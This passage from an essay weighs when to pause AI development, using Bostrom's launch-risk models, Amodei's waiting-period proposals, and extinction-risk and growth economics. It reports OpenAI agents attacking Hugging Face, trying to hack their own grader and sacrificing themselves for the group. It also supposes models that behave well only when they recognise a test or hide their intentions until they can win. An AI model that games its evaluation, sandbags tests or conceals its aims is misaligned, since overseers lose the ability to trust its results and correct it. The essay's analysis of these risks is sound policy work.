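If the launch risk is zero, waiting cannot reduce it, and any chance of being overtaken by a dangerous rival is a reason to hurry. A small risk can lead to nearly the same conclusion. Suppose the risk is 1% today and would be 0.5% after a year, while a rival's project has a 10% risk. Waiting then helps only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 5%. So the case for speed is strongest for people who think their own project is already very safe, and they need good evidence that it is. Huang's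 figure of zero also covers only the end of the world by 2030, and leaves out smaller disasters and anything that happens later.

*AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Huang has suggested the alarm over AI's cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. AI companies may benefit if people believe their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. But Nvidia benefits when AI companies race to buy chips, so both sides' motives are suspect and can't settle which side is right.

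Governments are also suspicious of calls for a slowdown. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the American president describes the push for one as a plot that benefits China, while Chinese state media describe it as an American strategy to contain their country. These beliefs make an agreement harder to reach, but they also suggest that a slowdown by one country alone would not reassure the other.

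### Pausing first, then negotiating

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project draw almost the opposite conclusion from the short American lead. They think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk from superintelligence very small. A lead of 6 to 12 months can't provide that much time, so they propose pausing at once and resuming only if talks with China fail.

Whether a pause for talks is worth trying depends on how likely the talks are to succeed and how much failure would raise the risk. Suppose the United States would face a 20% launch risk if it used its whole lead for safety work, but a 5% risk if an agreement gave both countries years to study the problem. Suppose also that a pause for talks that failed would use up some of the lead and raise the risk to 22%. Success would then lower the risk by 15 points and failure would raise it by two, so the pause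 would be worth trying if the talks had more than about a 12% chance of success. If failure let a careless rival get ahead and raised the risk to 30%, the chance of success would have to be above 40%.

The plan therefore makes most sense if the talks are quick, or if the United States can stop China from catching up during them. Lifland would try to slow China down if the talks failed, to gain time for more safety work. Waiting until then to start could let China catch up during the talks, but starting earlier might make China less willing to agree.

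A pause might show China that the United States is serious, as Lifland hopes, but it would also give China less reason to hurry towards a deal, since it would be catching up while the talks went on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the lead as a source of bargaining power. According to Axios, he said that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. The United States would keep some of that bargaining power by setting a deadline for the pause and extending it only if the talks were making progress.

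The two sides can start with less than a complete treaty. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow anyone down, but it might help each government judge whether the other takes the danger seriously.

### The race against a German bomb

A government can also be wrong about whether it has a rival. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could be split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was already interested. Fear of a German bomb became the main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first.

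The project began in earnest in 1942. That year, the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists continued reactor research on a much smaller scale. The Americans did not know this. They later sent a team called the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies across Europe and find out how far German scientists had got. In November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by a German physicist in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

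Work on the American bomb continued after the Germans gave up on theirs. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had stopped, he asked to leave, and he left by the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds before the bombs were used. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

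The Americans' early fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. Their mistake about the race therefore does not show that they were wrong to start the project. But a government can race for years against a rival that has dropped out, and a project may continue after its original reason has disappeared because people have found new reasons for it. A developer that says it must hurry because of a rival should therefore decide in advance what evidence about the rival would persuade it to slow down.

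Secrecy can also help create a real rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. His warning and reports from Soviet spies helped start the project.

The wartime case is weaker evidence that the present AI race is imaginary, because Americans know much more about Chinese AI than they knew about German uranium research. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. Americans know less about unreleased models, and less still about what Chinese leaders intend. They cannot tell from an eight-month gap between models whether those leaders are determined to build superintelligence first or would accept a deal to slow down.

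## The case for slowing down once there is something to study

A developer with a lead of a few months can use it up only once, and the public may not have much patience for repeated pauses. Some people therefore take a middle position between stopping now and racing on, and care mostly about when to pause. They think a pause will do the most good once the dangerous system, or something close to it, exists and researchers can examine it. At the dam, this was the plan to build the new gate quickly and then test it on the bank.

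### Fast progress once the system exists

Bostrom has worked out this view in the most detail. He divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch, and Phase 2 is any further time they choose to wait before using it widely. His simpler models assume that safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, but in this model the share changes.

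During Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems and theory, and don't know which design the final system will use, so safety progress is moderate. Once the system exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". The burst fades because researchers solve the easiest problems first. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then several years at roughly the Phase 1 rate. After that, he expects very slow progress that depends on basic research or entirely new designs.

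If research removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year during some stage, the risk shrinks at the rate r = −ln(1 − *g*), as in the simpler model. The launch risk after several stages is

launch risk = p₀ × exp(−r₁t₁ − r₂t₂ − r₃t₃ − …)

where p₀ is the risk at the start and each *t* is the number of years spent in that stage.

Suppose that after the system is ready, research removes risk at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on. A launch risk of 20% then falls to 11.2% after three months and 5.6% after 15 months. Another year would remove only about 0.6 of a percentage point, while a year's delay costs about 2.3 points in Bostrom's basic model, so the best pause is 15 months. These invented rates give the following results for other starting risks:

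| Launch risk when the system is ready | Best pause at Bostrom's death rate (2.5% a year) | Launch risk after that pause | Best pause at the actual death rate (about 0.75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% | 15 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% | 15 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 14.1% | 6¼ years |
| 80% | 3 years | 18.6% | 6¼ years |

When progress was steady at 10% a year and the initial risk was 20%, correcting the death rate lengthened the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. Here the correction makes no difference at that initial risk, because little is left to gain from waiting by the time the pause ends. Bostrom's own results, which also include discounting and a dislike of gambling, follow the same pattern. If the first stages of Phase 2 are productive, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

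He also considers the case where the death rate from other causes changes when the system arrives. AI that is almost ready for launch might spread the ability to make biological weapons or help to start a major war. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pause a little. If medicine instead cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically so with a 3% discount rate.

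### Why hurry first

The same reasoning can favour speeding up Phase 1 before slowing down in Phase 2, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose a year of research removes a tenth of the risk remaining at launch. If a later pause will bring that risk down to 5.6% anyway, the extra year removes less than 0.6 points, far less than the 2.3 points lost to a year's delay. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, people alive today would therefore do best to reach Phase 2 sooner than they otherwise would.

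The advice to hurry through Phase 1 is much less secure than the advice to pause afterwards. At the actual death rate, a year's delay loses only about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the benefit of another year of Phase 1 research is almost enough to offset that. Hurrying also makes sense only if the pause follows. If hurrying cuts three years off Phase 1, the system arrives with a launch risk of 20% rather than 14.6%. A 15-month pause would lower those risks to 5.6% and 4.1%, leaving a difference of 1.5 points. Without the pause, everyone faces the full extra 5.4 points in exchange for an earlier launch that is worth less than two points at the actual death rate.

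Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to control than the length of Phase 1. Technical difficulty and competition for investment largely determine how long Phase 1 lasts, whereas a few company leaders or officials might choose how long to wait afterwards. The leading developer could use its lead to pause. This would need no new regulator, and the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But leads are only a few months long, much shorter than most of the pauses in the table. For a longer pause, rivals would have to wait too. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

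### Letting the tests decide

A 15-month pause is too long if the system turns out to be safe and may be too short if it doesn't. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first exists. Its launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with an average of 50%. Research then lowers the true risk, quickly at first and more slowly later.

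Each time research has cut the risk by another 20%, the developers run a test. The system's chance of failing the test equals its current launch risk, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. The developers then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each risk level. They multiply it by the chance that a system at that level would get the result they saw, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%.

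By the first test, the seven possible risks have fallen to 0.8%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 64%, 76% and 79.2%. The estimated launch risk then develops like this:

| After | If the system has passed every test | If nobody runs tests | If it has failed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 23.8% | 40% | 64.3% |
| Two tests | 13.4% | 32% | 56.2% |
| Three tests | 8.5% | 25.6% | 46.6% |

Research alone would cut the estimate from 50% to 25.6% by the third test. Three passes lower it to 8.5%, while three failures leave it near 50% despite the research. The tests are crude, though. They can identify a terrible system, but three passes hardly distinguish a fairly safe system from one that is still quite dangerous. A system that started at 99% has less than a 4% chance of passing all three, compared with 66% for one that started at 20% and 91% for one that started at 5%.

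About every 18 days, the developers choose whether to launch or wait. Bostrom finds the best choice at each point by starting at the end of the period and working backwards. The result is a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible series of test results. Developers who follow it launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait if it keeps failing. Compared with the best pause of fixed length, this sometimes allows an earlier launch and sometimes a safer one. The gains in the model are small because the tests are few and crude.

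Tests also become less frequent as research slows down. If research removes 90% of the risk a year, a test is due about every five weeks. At 10% a year, tests are about two years apart, and at 2% they are 11 years apart. Most of what the developers can learn therefore comes in the first months, which is another reason to pause then.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. A system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass every time, and its passes would be no evidence that it was safe. The developers also have to be willing to act on a failure. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development requires: making new capabilities safe, judging how large the risk is, and holding capabilities back when necessary. Research and testing in Phase 2 would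 improve the first two but not the third, which may be hardest to exercise when a valuable system is ready to launch. Bostrom accepts that testing is of little use unless decision-makers can and will respond to the results.

### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei reached a similar view about timing by watching the models change. In his September essay, he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

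Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage, but some agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

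His account of 2023 is plausible for alignment research, but the open letter of that year also asked for audits, regulators and shared safety rules. People could have worked on those without a dangerous model to study. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed, said that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately.

There are now 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to help develop such tools because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a personal comment, Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind said the tools had to exist before anyone needed them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. The request is in effect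 for option value. The tools would take resources to build now and might never be needed, but without them nobody can choose a late pause.

Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
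- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. In his second essay, in November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with them.

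### Waiting periods

The November essay also makes a more precise proposal. After an AI company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants this speed limit to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, companies use their models for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, as they have long done. At the other, a model might design its successor, which designs the next, without any person understanding the process.

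The proposal can be seen as splitting Bostrom's late pause into a series of shorter ones. If superintelligence arrives through many small advances, there may be no single moment when Phase 2 begins, but each new model gives researchers something new to examine. The rule would still let them use the model for safety research during the wait. If the agency lengthened the wait after bad results, it would be following the kind of policy Bostrom recommends, whereas a fixed wait would end whatever the tests showed.

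A company might avoid the waiting period by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater". Research also continues during the wait, using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. For this reason, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect a much shorter delay than Amodei's year or two.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In Bostrom's testing model, if research removes risk at 90% a year, no test would fall due within 14 days, one would within 60 days, and two would within 90. Real evaluators can run more than one test in two weeks, but they would have little time to investigate a worrying result before the company started using the model.

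Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. This pause comes before the new model exists, when Bostrom expects research to be less productive. But security has to improve before the model exists, as Christiano argues.

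### "Pause to do what?"

Tech Times UK reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who put this question to Senator Sanders in September 2026, would support a pause if it were used to make sure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of self-improvement) were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors".

Patel's question is a good test of any pause, but supporters of an earlier pause can answer it. Christiano wants time to secure weights and research secrets, and that work can start before anyone has built the dangerous system. Patel's condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because developers would have to know that their models were robustly aligned, and present tests may not show this.

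Another objection concerns public opinion. In November, Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who thinks it is too early to pause. The subtitle of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is one argument from their conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom similarly worries that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to accept another when it would help.

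Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The best time to pause depends more directly on how effective a late pause would be and how likely people are to miss the chance for one. Suppose the public will accept only one pause of 15 months. At the invented rates above, it would remove 72% of the launch risk if it began when the system was ready, but only 12% if it were used during Phase 1. Saving the pause for later is then better unless the chance that the right moment passes before anyone acts is above about 83%. If a late pause were only twice as effective as an early one, the cut-off would be 50%. Someone can expect an explosion soon without expecting everyone to miss the right moment, though a fast explosion would leave little time to act.

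The calculation assumes that an early pause uses up the public's patience, but a pause might add to it instead. Some campaigners want a company to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", hoping that the stop itself would show people how serious the danger is. Grace thinks that people in AI exaggerate the danger of involving the public. There is little evidence either way, because no leading developer has stopped work for long enough to find out.

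### Steps that may be too small

Other critics think Amodei's measures hardly count as slowing down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to Amodei's year or two, but Anthropic has not promised to wait that long on its own. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

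Amodei defends the six-week delay as long compared with the gaps between American companies. That comparison measures how much ground Anthropic gives up in the race, but the safety gain depends on how much work the company can do in six weeks. A delay can be a large sacrifice for the company and still be too short to solve the problem. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry and using its position to spread good safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz doubts that spreading Anthropic's practices justifies this, because he considers even those badly inadequate.

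Amodei's plan also relies on people noticing when they are close to danger. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see their own hand. Häggström, who thinks the driver has to stop, first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, then changed the figure to 85 after reading the November essay.

How much slowing down helps a driver approaching a cliff in fog depends on how far the driver can see. On a dry road, with a second to react, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 prevents the fall, but slowing to 85 doesn't. If the driver can see only one metre, neither speed is safe. Similarly, slowing AI development works if warning signs appear early enough for developers to respond. The Hugging Face attack was one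 such sign, and it came while the agents were still too weak to do great harm. A system that hid its intentions until it could win might give no warning.

This uncertainty also affects what governments should limit. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. That requires someone to recognise those levels in time. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would work even if nobody could tell how dangerous the latest model was, though it would also slow research on harmless ones.

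### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants AI development to slow down but does not want Amodei to decide how much. He argues that a company's moral concerns can't be relied on to match its interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. He thinks the evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would make AI companies pay when their products hack websites, and expects they would then slow down on their own.

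Thompson (2026) raises a similar doubt about motives in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepting that the calls for pacing may be sincere but pointing out that a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. OpenAI, one of those laboratories, argued in June 2026 that democratic governments, rather than companies, must ultimately set the rules, a day before Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

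Amodei's November proposals partly address Karpf's objection. They would make testing and embedded evaluators compulsory, let the government block dangerous models even inside a company, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. They would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not enough, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives by itself. Until these proposals become law, the 14-day wait remains a voluntary experiment, and Anthropic decides which of its models are advanced enough for the wait to apply.

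## What waiting costs, and whose survival counts

How much harm it does to delay a dangerous project depends on whose survival counts. In his calculations for existing people, Bostrom counts the loss from delay as the lives that end before the launch. On the impersonal view, what matters most is that humanity survives to have future generations. Ordinary deaths from cancer or old age do not threaten that, so waiting is harmful only because some other disaster might wipe humanity out first.

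### When only humanity's survival matters

Binder worked out the best timing on this assumption in the 2021 forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Call the launch risk *p* and the background risk of extinction *b* per year. Another year of waiting gives some other disaster a chance *b* of ending humanity. As with deaths among existing people, this counts as a loss only if the launch would have worked. Humanity should therefore wait as long as

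yearly fall in launch risk > b × (1 − p)

If the launch risk starts at p₀ and shrinks steadily at the rate r, as in Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(b + r) / b ]

and the launch risk at the end of the wait is b / (b + r). For a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formulas give these results:

| Background risk of extinction per year | Best wait | Launch risk at the end of the wait | Chance that humanity survives both dangers |
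|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84.4% |
| 2.6% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

Dividing the background risk by ten adds only about 21 or 22 years to the wait, so a planner can be quite wrong about that risk and still choose a sensible date.

The rule assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk for good, perhaps because a well-aligned superintelligence would prevent wars and stop engineered diseases. If a launch removed only part of the risk, only that part would count against waiting. With a background risk of 1% a year, it would be worth waiting 14 years before a launch that halved the risk, rather than the eight years for one that ended it. A launch that left the background risk unchanged would do nothing for humanity's survival, so the rule would give no reason to launch.

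Binder also shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch is. Without a launch, extinction is eventually certain, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. This conclusion depends on taking an extremely long view. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without a launch, and people might find another way to make the world safe in that time.

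The same formulas show how much sooner a selfish actor would launch. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would want to launch once the risk from launching had fallen to 8.7%. If the chance of human extinction were only 0.1% a year, humanity would do better to wait another 21 years, until the risk from launching was 0.9%.

### State risks and step risks

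In the terms of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the background risk in this rule is a state risk and the launch risk is a step risk. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable situation and adds up for as long as the situation lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2040 than by 2030. A step risk comes from making a change, such as launching a superintelligence, and depends on how well people make it rather than on how long they spend beforehand.

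The distinction explains why people who all fear extinction can disagree about how fast to proceed. Someone who worries mainly about state risks wants to leave the current state quickly, while someone who worries mainly about step risk wants time to prepare for the step. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risks before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. This was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware mostly undesirable.

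One reader, Kenzi Amodei, raised the "Great Filter" as a reason to doubt this. The Great Filter is whatever explains why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. If civilisations usually destroy themselves at about our stage, the present situation may be more dangerous than it looks. A misaligned superintelligence is a poor candidate for the filter, because it might well spread through space and be visible itself. The filter could also lie far in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, so the absence of visible civilisations is weak evidence about how dangerous the next few decades are.

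### The same project, a different answer

In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait for existing people is eight months from the same starting point. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival and expects a background risk of 0.1% should wait 29 years. The two waits differ because of which deaths count against waiting, not because of any fact about the project.

The gap is smaller if the model uses the actual death rate, and many people care about both aims:

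| What the planner wants to protect | Best wait |
|---|---|
| The lives of existing people, at Bostrom's death rate (2.5% a year) | 8 months |
| The lives of existing people, at the actual death rate (about 0.75%) | About 11 years |
| Existing lives and humanity's survival, with equal weight | About 16 years |
| Humanity's survival alone | 29 years |

Equal weight here means that the planner considers losing the long lives of everyone alive today as bad as losing humanity's future.

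Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a planner who counts existing lives always has at least as much to lose from a year's delay as one who cares only about humanity's survival. How long to wait also depends on the background risk of extinction, so planners who agree on values may still choose different dates. If that risk were 1% a year, even the planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait just eight years.

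The survival-only rule gives no weight to a pandemic like Covid, which may have killed more than 25 million people, unless the pandemic makes extinction more likely. Few people could accept that, just as few could accept ignoring future generations completely.

### How large the background risk is

Natural disasters contribute very little to the risk of human extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural risk from how long humans have already survived. If the chance of natural extinction were one in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting the 200,000 years they have. At one in 87,000, they would have had about a one in ten chance. The true figure is therefore almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes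 earlier human species, has lasted about two million years, which suggests a figure below one in 870,000.

A long record of survival might show only that we were lucky, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would usually see a short record. Suppose the risk of extinction were one in 1,000 a year and people typically needed a million years to develop science. The few who developed it before dying out would mostly have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years. In a model where science arises by a single chance event, correcting for this luck always less than doubles the upper bound on the risk. The correction is severe only if science could almost never arise early, which they consider implausible. The bound also fits the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted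 more than 1.7 million years.

With a background risk of one in 87,000, the best wait in the example would be about 71 years. But the bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so it excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the highest natural rate consistent with the record.

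The best-known estimates for human-made dangers come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). That means extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse. He gives unaligned AI a one in ten chance and engineered pandemics one in 30. Subtracting AI from his overall figure leaves about 7% per century, or a little under 0.1% a year. At that rate, the best wait when the launch risk starts at 20% would be about 31 years.

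These estimates are judgements, because nobody can count past cases of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that some dangers are extremely rare, others have never occurred, and several might combine in ways hard to predict. Ord says his figures show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size would change the best wait to about 21 or 42 years.

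Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad think some of the estimates are too high, including the one for engineered pandemics. Experts surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, close to Ord's total. This agreement supports his estimate less than it seems to, because the survey came from the Oxford institute where he worked and the respondents were also guessing.

The background risk also changes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, four years after the book, Ord thought climate risk had fallen, partly because countries were on course to emit less than in the worst scenarios and partly because scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme predictions of warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire and funding for arms reduction was collapsing. He saw mixed news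 on pandemics, since scientists had developed Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but language models might help more people make dangerous pathogens.

Governments can therefore make a delay safer. If better vaccines and arms control halved a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait would lengthen from 29 years to about 36, and humanity's chance of surviving both dangers would rise from 96.2% to 97.8%.

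### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

Some economists argue that slow progress is itself dangerous. In 2020 Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth could increase the danger at first but improve the long-run chance of survival, because people would spend fewer years in the dangerous period.

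In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop the argument in two parts. First, faster progress means less time at each level of technology. If a certain set of weapons creates a risk of 0.1% a year until better defences arrive, getting those defences in 50 years rather than 100 roughly halves the total risk. Second, as people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable, so they give up more for safety. The yearly risk first rises with growth and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after an economist who thought that inequality does the same as countries develop.

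*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula for yearly risk in a recent version of the model:

yearly risk = constant × C^ε × x^β

Here C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. The number ε measures how fast danger grows with consumption, and β measures how well restraint reduces it. Suppose ε is 1 and β is 2. If output grows fourfold and people halve the share they consume, they still consume twice as much as before. Doubling consumption doubles the risk, but halving the share divides it by four, so the risk is half what it was.

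Faster economic growth might reduce the total risk, as a hypothetical case shows. The risk is 0.1% a year until people are four times as rich as today, when they start spending enough on safety to remove it. Reaching that point takes 69 years with growth of 2% a year, for a total risk of 6.7%, but only 46 years with growth of 3%, for a total risk of 4.5%. If the faster growth also raised the annual risk by half, to 0.15%, the total would return to 6.7%, and with any larger increase, faster growth would raise the total risk.

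Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration usually raises the total risk only if policy fails badly or if the acceleration itself adds enough danger. In the 2025 version, they criticise models that treat zero growth as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In the original paper, Aschenbrenner found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid in the end if danger grows quickly with the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns.

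This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it gives much less support to racing ahead with AI. The 2024 result is about speeding up every kind of technology equally. Pausing training of the largest AI models would slow one kind while work on vaccines, clean energy and computer security continued, though without the help of newer models. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

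The argument also depends on societies using their wealth to become safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this, for example among AI companies racing each other.

### How much risk a richer future is worth

A successful launch might also make people much richer, which the timing rule for humanity's survival ignores. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction this gain could justify. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of ending humanity. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The 1% risk therefore costs about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI.

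They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the gain from growth. How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Relative risk aversion measures both this and how much people dislike gambling. If it is 1, every doubling of income is worth as much as the last. If it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

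| Relative risk aversion | How long to use the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year rather than 1%, it costs about 12% of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. The answer depends strongly on numbers that nobody knows, and Jones admits that he made up both risks.

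Jones's formula also implies that people with different incomes may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 times to someone who consumes twice the average. For the same 10% growth, the poorer person should accept a risk of up to 4% a year, and the richer person less than 0.8%.

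In another version of the model, the risk comes all at once, as with a launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest launch risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income at once | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
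| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When relative risk aversion is 2 or 3, even unlimited income adds only a limited amount to the value of a life, so it cannot justify a large risk of losing that life. Longer lives can justify such a risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of death. As in Bostrom's model, the case for taking large risks therefore rests mostly on the hope of longer lives.

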